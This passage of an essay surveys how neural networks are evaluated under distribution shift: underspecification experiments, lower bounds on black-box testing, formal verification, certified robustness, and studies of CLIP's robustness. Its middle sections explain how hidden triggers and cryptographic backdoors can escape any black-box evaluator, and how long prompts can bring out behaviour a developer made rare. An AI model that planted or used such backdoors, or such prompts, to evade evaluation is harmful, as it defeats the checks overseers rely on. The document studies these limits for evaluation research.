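The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary images poorly predicted its score on distorted ones, so picking the copy with the best test score would not have helped. But pixelation lowered the average score by about 56 percentage points, while the standard deviation between copies was only 2.4 points. Most of the drop was therefore common to all the copies and not due to luck in training.

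D'Amour and colleagues found similar patterns in medicine. They trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, then tested them on images from a camera type missing from the training data. The copies differed more on this camera than on the standard test. Two copies that gave similarly reliable probabilities on the familiar cameras clearly differed in reliability on the new one. The evidence from a skin-disease model was weaker. Its copies seemed to differ systematically on only one of the four skin types that the researchers examined statistically, and they describe that analysis as exploratory.

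*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) gives good evidence that copies of a network can be about equally good on the training distribution, and that the ordinary test isn't simply too small to detect real differences between them. Jordan trained 60,000 copies of an image classifier in full. Their test scores differed by up to 1.4 percentage points, but this was almost entirely noise. When Jordan split the test set in half, the best quarter of copies on one half scored only 0.02% above average on the other. When the training and test distributions differed, however, the real differences between copies became large. The ordinary test therefore measured performance on the old inputs accurately but revealed almost nothing about how the copies would differ on new ones.

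These experiments are limited evidence about current systems because BERT and ResNet-50 are old, small models. Not every shift separated the copies, either. In McCoy's study, the copies were reasonably consistent in five of the six main categories of trick sentences. The researchers also found the differences by testing, but on different inputs. D'Amour and colleagues recommend more such stress tests, for example on particular groups of patients or on pairs of inputs that differ in one detail. These tests help if someone has thought of the relevant change beforehand. But in a simplified network that D'Amour and colleagues analysed mathematically, each trained copy has a small shift that can triple its error while hardly affecting the other copies, so a stress test that exposes one copy's weakness may miss another's.

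### Srivastava's lower bound

The experiments leave open whether a better statistical analysis could get more information out of the same test results. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a single-author preprint from February 2026, Srivastava tries to show that it could not. The paper compares a safe model with an unsafe one that gives exactly the same outputs except on certain inputs, called triggers. Triggers can be ordinary conditions. One of Srivastava's examples is snow, for a self-driving car whose developers rarely tested it in snow.

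Triggers make up a share ε of test inputs and a larger share δ of inputs in use. L is the unsafe model's average loss on triggers minus its average loss on other inputs. The evaluator has to estimate the model's risk in use from the results of m random tests.

The argument has four steps.

1. All m tests miss the triggers with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ.
2. If they do, the results look the same whichever model the evaluator has.
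3. The two models' risks in use differ by at least δL, so an estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint is off by at least δL/2.
4. If each model is equally likely and the results cannot separate them, the estimate lands on the wrong side half the time.

Putting these together, Srivastava proves that for at least one of the two models, the average error of any estimate is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

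In the scanner example, ε = 1/100,000, δ = 0.1, L = 1 and m = 10,000, so the bound is about 0.023. The unsafe model's failure rate in use is 10 percentage points higher than the safe one's, and whatever formula the evaluator uses, the estimate for one of the two models is off by at least 2.3 percentage points on average. The true minimum error is higher, because a slightly tighter version of the last two steps doubles the bound.

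The bound falls as the number of tests grows. After the roughly 300,000 random tests needed to find the scanner's fault with 95% probability, the bound is about 0.001. So the result matters when the number of tests is small compared with 1/ε. Since the evaluator does not know ε, they do not know how many tests would be enough.

#### Evaluators who choose their questions

Real evaluators also choose questions, look at the answers and follow up on anything suspicious. Srivastava's bound for them is much weaker. The proof scatters the triggers at random over all possible inputs, so every question has the same chance ε of hitting one and choosing questions doesn't help. The bound becomes (εL/4)(1 − mε), which with the same numbers is about 0.000002, ten thousand times smaller than before.

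This is because, as Srivastava points out, randomly scattered triggers are on average just as rare in use as in testing. Srivastava concludes that a large gap between ε and δ must therefore come from cryptography. In the cryptographic version, each input has two parts, and it is a trigger only if a secret function turns one part into the other. Someone with the secret key can produce triggers at will, so every input in use can be a trigger, but an evaluator without the key has practically no chance of finding one.

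This theorem needs strong assumptions. It relies on standard but unproven ideas about which functions are hard to reverse, and it assumes that the evaluator cannot compute the secret function even in the easy direction. Srivastava acknowledges that the result fails without this second assumption. But if the function is completely hidden, the cryptography seems unnecessary, because a long secret password in the input would hide the triggers just as well. Either way, someone must know the secret and put it into the inputs that the model receives in use. That is a realistic concern with sabotage, but inputs that are unfamiliar because of snow or a hospital scanner contain no secret key.

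#### Looking inside the model

Srivastava also shows that evaluators can estimate a model's risk in deployment if they have a probe that detects triggers from the model's internals. If the probe correctly recognises a share α₁ of triggers and a share α₀ of other inputs, its quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1. Evaluators can then estimate the risk to within r, with probability of failure at most η, using (18/γ²r²) × ln(12/η) random inputs from deployment and the same number from testing.

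The theorem requires inputs from deployment, so it assumes that the evaluator can get representative ones, which is the point in doubt. If the evaluator can get them, and someone can judge the model's answers to them, a simple test needs far fewer inputs. With a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, the theorem requires about 1.5 million inputs from each setting to estimate the risk to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Counting failures on about 18,000 inputs from deployment would give the same precision and confidence.

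The proof also contains an abandoned calculation, and its formula for correcting the probe's mistakes is wrong in general. Suppose a model fails on every input, making its average loss 1, and the probe recognises 80% of triggers and 90% of other inputs. The formula gives a loss of 1.14 on triggers, which is impossible. These errors do not affect the lower bound for random tests, which has a separate proof that uses standard methods. But the preprint does not establish that access to a model's internals solves the problem.

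### Backdoors and adversarial prompts

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved a stronger result for the case where the trainer is malicious. A backdoor is a hidden flaw that makes the model misbehave on inputs that carry a secret signal. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the clean and altered versions differ just by querying them. They also proved that some backdoors stay hidden even from an inspector who sees all the weights and training data, but only for certain simple kinds of network and under further assumptions about computational difficulty. Srivastava notes that this work concerns sabotage during training, while his own cryptographic theorem concerns secret information while the model is in use. Neither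 shows that an honest developer will create a backdoor by accident.

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied prompts that bring out behaviour a developer has made rare. Their theorem assumes that a language model acts like a mixture of a well-behaved and a badly behaved component, and that the two produce text different enough to tell them apart. Under these assumptions, if the bad component has any weight at all, some long enough prompt makes bad behaviour likely.

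The model uses the prompt as evidence about which component is producing the text. Suppose the odds of the bad component start at one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt is twice as probable under the bad component as under the good one. Each sentence doubles the odds, so after 20 sentences they are about even. A test with short, ordinary prompts would almost never show the behaviour.

The theorem does not apply if training removes the bad component completely, and a real model may not behave like a fixed mixture. It also proves only that such a prompt exists. An attacker still has to find the prompt, fit it within the model's length limit and get it past any filters.

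### Worst-case and typical claims

All of these theorems are about the worst case. Under Srivastava's theorem, every way of estimating risk from m random tests fails on some model. Srivastava states that the bounds do not imply that ordinary training often produces such models. Showing that would require different evidence.

The difference has a large effect on the error. In the scanner example, suppose a developer has good reason to think, before any testing, that only 1 in 100 models trained this way has the fault. A developer who always predicts that the model is safe will then be wrong by 10 percentage points about one time in a hundred, for an average error of about 0.1 percentage points, compared with Srivastava's bound of 2.3. The 1 in 100 figure has to come from experience with earlier models or from knowledge of how training works, because the clean test gives almost the same results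 whether or not the model has the fault. The figure may be wrong if the new model is unlike the earlier ones.

Which kind of claim matters depends on who or what chooses the inputs. An attacker looks for the worst inputs, so a system that has to resist attackers needs a worst-case guarantee, and the theorems are directly relevant. A hospital buys a scanner for reasons unrelated to the network's weaknesses, so the typical effect of a new scanner matters more, and experience with other scanners is useful evidence. Models that can recognise tests would be closer to the case with an attacker, because their behaviour would depend on whether an input looked like a test.

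The retraining experiments come closest to evidence about typical models, because the researchers used ordinary training and planted nothing in the models. They show that models with equal test scores can behave very differently on new inputs, but not that this is usual. The spread between models reached 66 percentage points on one kind of sentence, but on photographs with changed brightness it was hardly wider than on the ordinary test. The theorems justify withholding a guarantee from a system whose only evidence is passing tests on familiar inputs, but they don't justify predicting that it will fail.

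Srivastava's bounds for black-box testing also apply only to evaluators who see a model's answers to a limited number of inputs. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a region, including triggers that no test would include.

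## The view that mathematical proof can replace testing

Supporters of formal verification accept the case against testing and conclude that proof can replace it. A certificate covers every input in a specified region, so unlike a test result, it still holds when the input distribution changes within that region. The developer has to describe the region and the property being proved mathematically, which supporters see as an advantage because a reviewer can then check the assumption about the inputs.

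### How a verifier covers every input

The two-node network from earlier, f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1), is small enough to verify by hand. Suppose its developer wants to prove that the output is never negative for inputs between −1 and 2.

An exact method checks each on/off pattern of the nodes. The second node is never on while the first is off, which leaves three patterns. The output is 0 when both nodes are off, x when only the first is on, and 2 − x when both are on. None of these is negative for the inputs in this range that produce its pattern, so the property holds.

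A network with N nodes can have up to 2ᴺ patterns, which is too many to list. Reluplex, an algorithm that Katz, Barrett and colleagues published in 2017, avoids checking most of them. It first treats each node's input and output as separate unknowns and looks for values that satisfy the network's linear equations and violate the property. It then repairs nodes whose values break the ReLU rule, and splits a node into its on and off cases only when repeated repairs fail. If no case has a solution, the property is proved. Katz and colleagues also showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known exact method is fast on every network.

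Bound propagation is faster but less precise. Its simplest version passes intervals through the network. For inputs between −1 and 2, the first node outputs between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so f(x) is at least 0 − 2×1 = −2. This bound is too low to prove the property because it combines an output of 0 from the first node with an output of 1 from the second, and no input produces both.

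A better version bounds each node with straight lines, which keep track of the input. Between −1 and 2, ReLU(x) is at least (2/3)x and ReLU(x − 1) is at most (1/3)(x + 1). Therefore

f(x) ≥ (2/3)x − (2/3)(x + 1) = −2/3.

This is closer but still inconclusive, so branch-and-bound splits the range at 0, where the first node switches on. Below 0, both nodes are off and the output is 0. Between 0 and 2, the first node returns exactly x, and the narrower range allows a tighter linear bound on the second node, ReLU(x − 1) ≤ x/2. So f(x) ≥ x − 2(x/2) = 0, which completes the proof. On large networks, the method saves time by splitting only where the bounds are too loose.

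If the developer had asked the verifier about inputs up to 3, it would have returned a counterexample, since f(3) = −1. The 10,000 tests between 0 and 1 missed this fault, but a proof about the same range would have missed it too, so the developer still has to think to check larger inputs.

### Network sizes and properties in the 2026 competition

An annual competition gives verifiers the same problems and time limits. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch-and-bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182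 with a counterexample. The table shows its results on six of the sets. Parameters are the weights and added constants.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ten rules about which turn to advise | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same label throughout a box around a sentence's rewordings | 418 | 662 | 0 |
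| Digit classifier with a learned model of slanting | 342,000–855,000 | Right label for every slant in a range | 64 | 8 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Right label after any small change to the pixels | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Right label after small changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Right label after changing each pixel value by up to 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

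Early verification runs on the aircraft networks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems with a time limit of 116 seconds each.

The number of parameters predicts difficulty poorly. VGG-16 has more than a thousand times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the winner settled all of the VGG-16 problems and only 62% of the transformer problems. The comparison is not quite fair, because the VGG-16 problems had an average of 20 minutes each and the transformer problems only 100 seconds. The transformer set also excluded images that a simple method could verify. Still, attention seems harder to bound than ReLU, even though these transformers had only two or three layers.

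Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This result calls for caution because the designers had also removed nearly all the problems with known counterexamples, so the set could hardly expose a false proof. The organisers penalised ACT for ten answers on other sets. Even the winner gave one wrong answer, on a set built with hidden counterexamples to catch faulty verifiers. Many verification algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their numbers. A certificate therefore depends on the verifier's software being correct. Ladner and colleagues propose, as a long-term goal, that tools output proofs that a separate program could check.

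Networks that are easy to verify also tend to be less accurate. One set in the competition used image classifiers trained to make proofs possible. The best of them on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, classified 85% of test images correctly. Another classified 84% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify its answers on 66% against changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value. For a network of the same design with a permitted change of 8/255, accuracy fell to 57% and the certified share to 35%.

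Most of the image certificates also cover only one photograph and images nearly identical to it. The next photograph the network receives will almost certainly be outside that set and will need its own proof.

### Randomised smoothing and one grey level

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, developed a method that works for networks of any size because it never looks at their weights. To classify an image, the method adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the network on many noisy copies and returns the most common label. Suppose the network gives that label with probability p, which is above one half. Then the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every image within a distance of

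R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the pixel values.

The formula comes from the worst case. Moving the image by a distance r moves all its noisy copies by r. The share of copies with the original label falls fastest if the network switches labels at a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. Then the share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than R.

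With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the certificate would cover changing one colour value of one pixel from its minimum to its maximum.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If a camera makes every value brighter by one grey level out of 255, nobody could see the difference, but the image has moved by √150,528/255, or about 1.52, which puts it outside the certificate. The classifier will almost certainly still give the right label, but the proof does not guarantee that. Fog, a new camera or evening light would move the image much further.

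A higher p can extend the certificate to one grey level, but p has to be about 0.9988. The method estimates p by sampling, which limits the R it can certify. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, then p is above 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and the largest R the method can certify is about 1.9. Two grey levels would need an R of 3.04. More noise also increases R for a given p, but at σ = 1 the noise's standard deviation equals the whole range from black to white, and the network makes more mistakes.

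The problem comes from measuring all changes by distance, which treats a uniform change in brightness like any other change of the same size. Describing brightness by a single number instead would let a verifier try to prove that the label stays the same for every brightness in a range.

### Learned descriptions of realistic inputs

Few realistic changes to an image are as simple as a change in brightness, and some, such as the effect of snow on a street sign, have no known equation. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, therefore used a second neural network to describe the change. This generator G takes an image x and a short list of numbers z, and returns a changed version of the image. Once G has been trained on pairs of clean and changed images, different values of z produce, for example, different amounts and kinds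 of fog. The verifier treats the generator and the classifier as one long network and tries to prove that the label is right for every z of size at most δ.

The generator's last layer uses smooth S-shaped functions, which cannot be split into on and off cases. Wu and colleagues first bound each function with straight lines. If the verifier finds a counterexample that exists only because the lines are too loose, the method adds a bent line that excludes it and reruns the verifier.

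They tried this on the first 100 test images that the classifier got right. The table gives the number of images certified for some of the changes.

| Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Digits, slanting | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Small photographs, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Small photographs, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

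The method certified nearly all images against brightness and blur, but almost none against larger rotations and slants. δ refers to the generator's internal numbers, not to an angle, so the same δ can mean different amounts of change for different images. In a separate experiment on digits, training on the generator's images raised the certified share at δ = 0.1 from 62% to 87%.

Verifiers have improved since then. The 2026 competition included problems of this kind with slanted digits, and six tools settled all 72 of them.

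Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on how good the generator is. They note that when a proof fails, a person can look at the counterexample to see whether the classifier or the generator caused the failure. A successful proof produces no counterexample, so nothing reveals a kind of fog that the generator never produces. The theory behind the generator also shows only that a real changed image is, with high probability, close to one the generator can produce, while the certificate covers only the images it produces exactly.

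In *VeriFlow* (AAAI 2026), Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner try to restrict proofs to plausible inputs in general. They train a flow model, an invertible network that turns random numbers from a simple distribution into realistic data. The model is designed to map the most probable part of the simple distribution exactly onto the most probable part of the learned data distribution. A developer can then ask for a proof that covers, say, the most typical 99% of inputs. This excludes images of pure noise but includes infinitely many images that are not in any dataset.

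Their verification experiment was much more limited. They checked whether slight changes to images of handwritten zeros could change the label given by a small classifier with 91% accuracy. One run for the whole region took 3.7 seconds, about as long as 160 to 170 separate proofs for single images. But the verifier behaved erratically when several networks were combined, so the researchers replaced the intended region with a small box that contained less than 1% of it. They say the running times may be optimistic.

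The flow model also failed one of the checks on whether it had learned the right distribution. Abu Zaid and colleagues conclude that its regions cover the typical digits well but probably also include some unrealistic images. Extra images make a proof harder to find but don't make it wrong. Leaving out rare images is a more serious safety problem. In the scanner example, the bad scans were 1 in 100,000 of the original inputs, so a region containing the most typical 99.9% of inputs could exclude all of them. If it did, a valid proof about that region would not reveal the problem at the hospital.

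### A bound on risk after a shift

Another approach bounds the new risk without describing individual images. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, state the bound

R(f, new) ≤ R(f, old) + L × W.

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the old inputs would have to move for their distribution to match the new one. L is a Lipschitz constant, the most the loss can change per unit of distance moved. The bound seems to solve the previous section's problem, because a developer can compute an upper limit for L from the network's weights and estimate W from unlabeled inputs.

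It requires that the right answer for any given input stay the same, that the developer know an upper limit for W, and that the loss change gradually. A loss that jumps from 0 to 1 when the label changes has no finite L, so the developer has to replace it with a smoother one.

These conditions are not enough, because the proof by Gokavarapu and colleagues compares the losses at two inputs as if both had the same right answers. For a spam filter that always answers "not spam", their formula gives L = 0, so the bound implies that the filter's risk stays the same after any shift. But if none of the old messages were spam and all the new ones are, its error rate rises from 0% to 100%. Repairing the bound requires assuming that the right answers also change slowly from one input to the next. One cannot confirm this from unlabelled inputs, just as one cannot use them to determine λ, the lowest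 combined error on old and new inputs in the theorem of Ben-David and colleagues.

Even with the repair, the bound is often vacuous. If the loss is at most 1, an added term of 1 or more guarantees only what was already certain. Brightening every image by one grey level makes W equal to 1.52, so L must be below 0.66 for the bound to be informative. For the shift to add at most one percentage point to the risk, L must be below 0.0066. The loss could then go from 0 to 1 only over a distance of at least 152, which is equivalent to brightening every pixel by 100 grey levels. A classifier that distinguishes similar objects needs to react to much smaller changes.

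The upper limits that developers can compute for L are usually much higher than its true value. A common method multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a distance. If each of ten layers can double a distance, the product is 1,024, and for a change of one grey level the bound adds about 1,560 to a risk that cannot exceed 1. In the two-node network, the layers have stretching factors of √2 and √5, so the method gives about 3.2, although the output never changes by more than 1 per unit of input.

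W is also hard to estimate from samples when inputs have many dimensions. In d dimensions, the error of the usual estimate from n samples shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d). With only ten dimensions, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many samples.

The bound is more useful for small systems that respond smoothly. Suppose a heating controller's loss changes by at most 0.02 per degree of measured temperature, including the effect of any change in the right answer, and an ageing sensor shifts the readings by half a degree on average. Then the risk rises by at most 0.01.

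### Compact proofs from interpretability

All of these methods treat the network as a collection of numbers to bound. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding how a network works makes it easier to prove something about it. They studied small transformers whose task is to output the largest number in a short list. With four positions and 64 possible values for each, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. A computer can check them all, but each extra position multiplies the number of checks by 64.

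The trained models solve the task with an attention head that gives most weight to the largest number and copies it to the output. A shorter proof uses this mechanism. For each possible largest number, it computes how much attention the smaller numbers could take away and how far they could push the output towards a wrong answer. If the right answer still scores highest in the worst case, the proof covers every list with that largest number without running the model on each one.

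Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to 151 trained models. Shorter proofs generally required more understanding of the mechanism and certified a lower accuracy. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more faithful explanation gave better bounds.

A proof based on an explanation of a network has to bound the effect of everything the explanation omits, on every input the proof covers. It therefore doesn't rely on the usual assumption that a mechanism found on some inputs also operates on others.

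The same requirement makes the approach hard to extend to large models. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects of up to 0.1 each. If they have random signs, they typically add up to about 1 or less, but a proof that uses no information about their structure has to allow for 10. Gross and colleagues identify the build-up of such errors as a key obstacle. Later work, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of a set of small networks trained on an algebra task, and did so about three times faster than checking every input. In both cases the researchers could list all possible inputs, so no input was unfamiliar.

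### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a much broader use of proof, based on three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a proven upper limit on the probability that it does not.

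The 2026 competition included a small version of this, in which a small network controls a simulated drone that moves in two dimensions. The world model is another small network, trained to approximate the drone's motion. The specification is a form of stability in which a quantity resembling energy must keep falling so that the drone settles down. Of 80 sets of starting states, α,β-CROWN proved the property for 68 and found counterexamples for the other 12.

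Engineers can sometimes avoid describing every input by limiting what a system can do. Nobody can list all the sensor readings and messages that might reach an AI system that controls an insulin pump. But a simple limiter between the system and the pump can cap the dose, and engineers can verify the limiter for every possible command. The cap then holds whatever the AI system does on an unfamiliar input. This only rules out doses above the cap, and a lower dose can still be wrong for a particular patient.

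Critics object that the world model has the same problem with unfamiliar inputs as the network. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to mathematical descriptions, and that nobody can describe the physical world well enough for strong guarantees about it. The drone proof applies to the network that approximates the drone, so if that network learned from flights in calm air, the proof may not hold for a real drone in a gust. Likewise, if a world model of a hospital left out one make of scanner, a system could be proved safe in the model and still be dangerous in the hospital.

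If a proof limits the probability of disaster to one in a million within the world model, but there is a 1% chance that reality differs from the model in some relevant way, the overall limit is about 1%. That figure depends almost entirely on confidence in the model, so a stronger proof would barely lower it.

Proponents reply that a world model can be deliberately cautious instead of trying to predict everything. For example, it can allow any wind up to a certain speed rather than forecast the wind. A proof then covers every case the model allows, and engineers need only check that real conditions stay within those limits. They can inspect such a model and compare it with known physics, which is much harder to do with a neural network's weights. The system can also monitor its surroundings during use and switch to a simple, safe fallback when observations contradict the model.

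This is a good answer for drones, power grids and other systems with well-understood physics and a safe fallback. It is weaker for a general-purpose chatbot, whose effects depend on what people do with its answers. The guarantee also depends on the monitor detecting unfamiliar situations before they cause harm, which the proof does not cover.

Proponents also expect AI to do much of the work of writing models and proofs, and recent progress gives this some support. The developers of Vibecheck, the verifier that came second in the 2026 competition, say they built it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. It settled 3,108 problems in the main track, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it. The competition also introduced a format that can express relations between several networks, which more complex specifications need.

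Proofs still cover only small parts of a language system. The sentence classifiers in the competition each had two layers and about 4,000 parameters. They judged whether a user was asking if the chatbot was human, or whether a question was medical. A separate, larger language model turned each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof did not cover that model. The designers generated rewordings of a sentence, drew the smallest box around their numbers and asked whether every point in the box got the right label. The winner settled all 1,080 of these problems, finding a counterexample in 61% of them. Some of the counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence, and a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box. No problem in the competition involved a model that writes text. In September 2026, one of the teams published *ZonoGPT*, a preprint on extending its methods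 to large GPT models.

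## The view that broader training removes most of the problem

Chatbots answer many questions that resemble nothing in their tests, and usually answer them well, although nobody has proved that they will. Supporters of broader training conclude that if developers train networks on enough varied data, few inputs will be unfamiliar. They also expect networks that do better on ordinary tests to do better on the inputs that remain unfamiliar. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, which researchers have trained by the thousand and compared on the same test sets.

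### How far accuracy fell on new test sets

In 2019, Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2, a second test set for ImageNet, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing classifiers were still 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on it than on the original test set.

Other test sets change the images more. ImageNet-C adds artificial noise, blur, weather effects or compression to the original test photographs, each at five strengths. ObjectNet shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The ResNet-50 copies that D'Amour and colleagues trained scored 50 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ordinary photographs.

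WILDS is a collection of shifts from real applications. Its tasks include classifying satellite images from later years than the training images, naming animals in photographs from cameras in new places, and finding tumours in tissue samples from a new hospital. Miller, Taori and colleagues found in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) that some classifiers that were right 95% of the time on tumour samples from hospitals in the training data did no better than chance on samples from the new hospital.

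Engineers had already developed special training algorithms for such shifts. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) fairly compared nine baseline algorithms on seven datasets. Careful ordinary training matched the state of the art on all seven, which suggested that developers should improve ordinary training instead of looking for a special method.

### Accuracy on the line

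Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to vision transformers. They measured each model's accuracy on familiar inputs and on new ones, and plotted one against the other. For many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal distribution function, which also appears in randomised smoothing. Statisticians call its use here the probit transform. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 98% to 99% becomes about eleven times as large as a rise from 50% to 51%. The constants a and b depend on the shift.

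Suppose a is 1 and b is −0.35. A model with 76% accuracy on the old inputs then gets 64% on the new ones, a model with 90% gets 82%, and a model with 99% gets 98%. As accuracy on the old inputs rises, accuracy on the new ones rises too, and the gap between them shrinks.

The table gives R² for some of the shifts, which is the share of the variation in new accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Shift | Models | R² |
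|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 to the same images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images to later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Animal photographs to new cameras, models pre-trained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| Animal photographs to new cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

In tests on several of these shifts, changing a model's size, how long it was trained or how much data it was trained on moved it along the line but not off it. This pattern is much more regular than the theory of Ben-David and colleagues would suggest, since their bound only limits how far the two accuracies can differ.

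The line is consistent with the evidence that training is underspecified. R² is high partly because the models range from very poor to excellent. D'Amour and colleagues found differences between copies with nearly equal ordinary scores, but over such a wide range those differences hardly affect R².

### CLIP and the dispute over its training data

If most models lie on the line, a model above it has an advantage that its ordinary score doesn't explain. Researchers call the height above the line effective robustness:

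effective robustness = new accuracy − the new accuracy that the line predicts.

On the line in the example, a model with 76% accuracy on the old inputs should get 64% on the new ones. If it gets 75% instead, its effective robustness is 11 percentage points.

CLIP, released in 2021, showed unusually large gains. OpenAI trained it to match 400 million images from the web with their captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the best match, so it needs no training on ImageNet. One version of CLIP and ResNet-101, an ordinary classifier, both scored 76.2% on ImageNet. But on ObjectNet, CLIP scored 72.3% and the ResNet 32.6%. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, CLIP scored 88.9% and the ResNet 37.7%. If the ResNet is close to the line, CLIP's effective robustness was about 40 points on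 ObjectNet and 51 on ImageNet-R. Other models trained on images with text have also proved robust, according to *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023).

The comparison slightly favors CLIP. The ResNet was trained on ImageNet photographs but not on the other kinds of test images, while CLIP had no special training on either. A small gap between a model's scores on ImageNet and on the other images is therefore less impressive for CLIP than it would be for the ResNet.

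In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang and colleagues looked for the cause of CLIP's robustness gains. They ruled out training set size, the use of captions and CLIP's loss function. Switching the training images from ImageNet to YFCC, a large collection from the photo-sharing site Flickr, changed robustness substantially. They concluded that the choice of training distribution mattered far more than anything else.

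This left two explanations. Varied images might teach a network features that work in any style, or the training data might already contain the styles that were supposed to be new in the test sets.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, searched LAION-400M, a public set of captioned images from the web, for close copies of test images. LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, while ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of only 0.04% of them. The copies seemed to raise accuracy, because a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M correctly classified up to 69% of the duplicated sketches but only 35% of those with no close counterpart.

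For each test image, the researchers then deleted every LAION image that resembled it more closely than any ImageNet training image did. When they retrained CLIP on the rest, its accuracy fell only slightly overall, so close copies could not be the main explanation.

But deleting copies of particular drawings leaves other drawings in the data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) found that at least 6.4% of the 187 million images left after the deletion, or about 12 million, were renditions. They built a classifier to separate photographs from renditions and used it to collect 57 million photographs. A CLIP model trained on these alone did noticeably worse on renditions. They conclude that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion" of generalisation to new domains. That seems a little strong, because they also found that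 training on photographs helps somewhat with renditions, and vice versa.

Together, the two studies suggest that CLIP benefited greatly from training on other images in the same style as the test images, but did not need the test images themselves. This is still good news for a developer who wants fewer failures in use, because adding drawings to the training data makes the model better at drawings. But then CLIP's scores on renditions are weak evidence of how it would handle a style missing from the web.

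### LAION-C and the comparison with humans

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tried to create images that even a web-scale training set would not contain. They started with ImageNet photographs of 16 kinds of object, such as dogs, boats and chairs, and applied six artificial distortions at five strengths. One distortion rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and another covers it with up to 1,200 small patches from other photographs. By a standard measure of the distance between sets of images, LAION-C was about 70 from LAION, and ImageNet-C was about 40 from it.

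Nineteen students classified the same kinds of images in a laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a category. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five strengths. EVA-G, the model in the first column, had the highest overall score.

| Distortion | EVA-G | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | ResNet-50 | Best human | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
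| Mosaic | 48.8 | 42.8 | 34.9 | 28.0 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Vertical lines | 53.6 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 18.8 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
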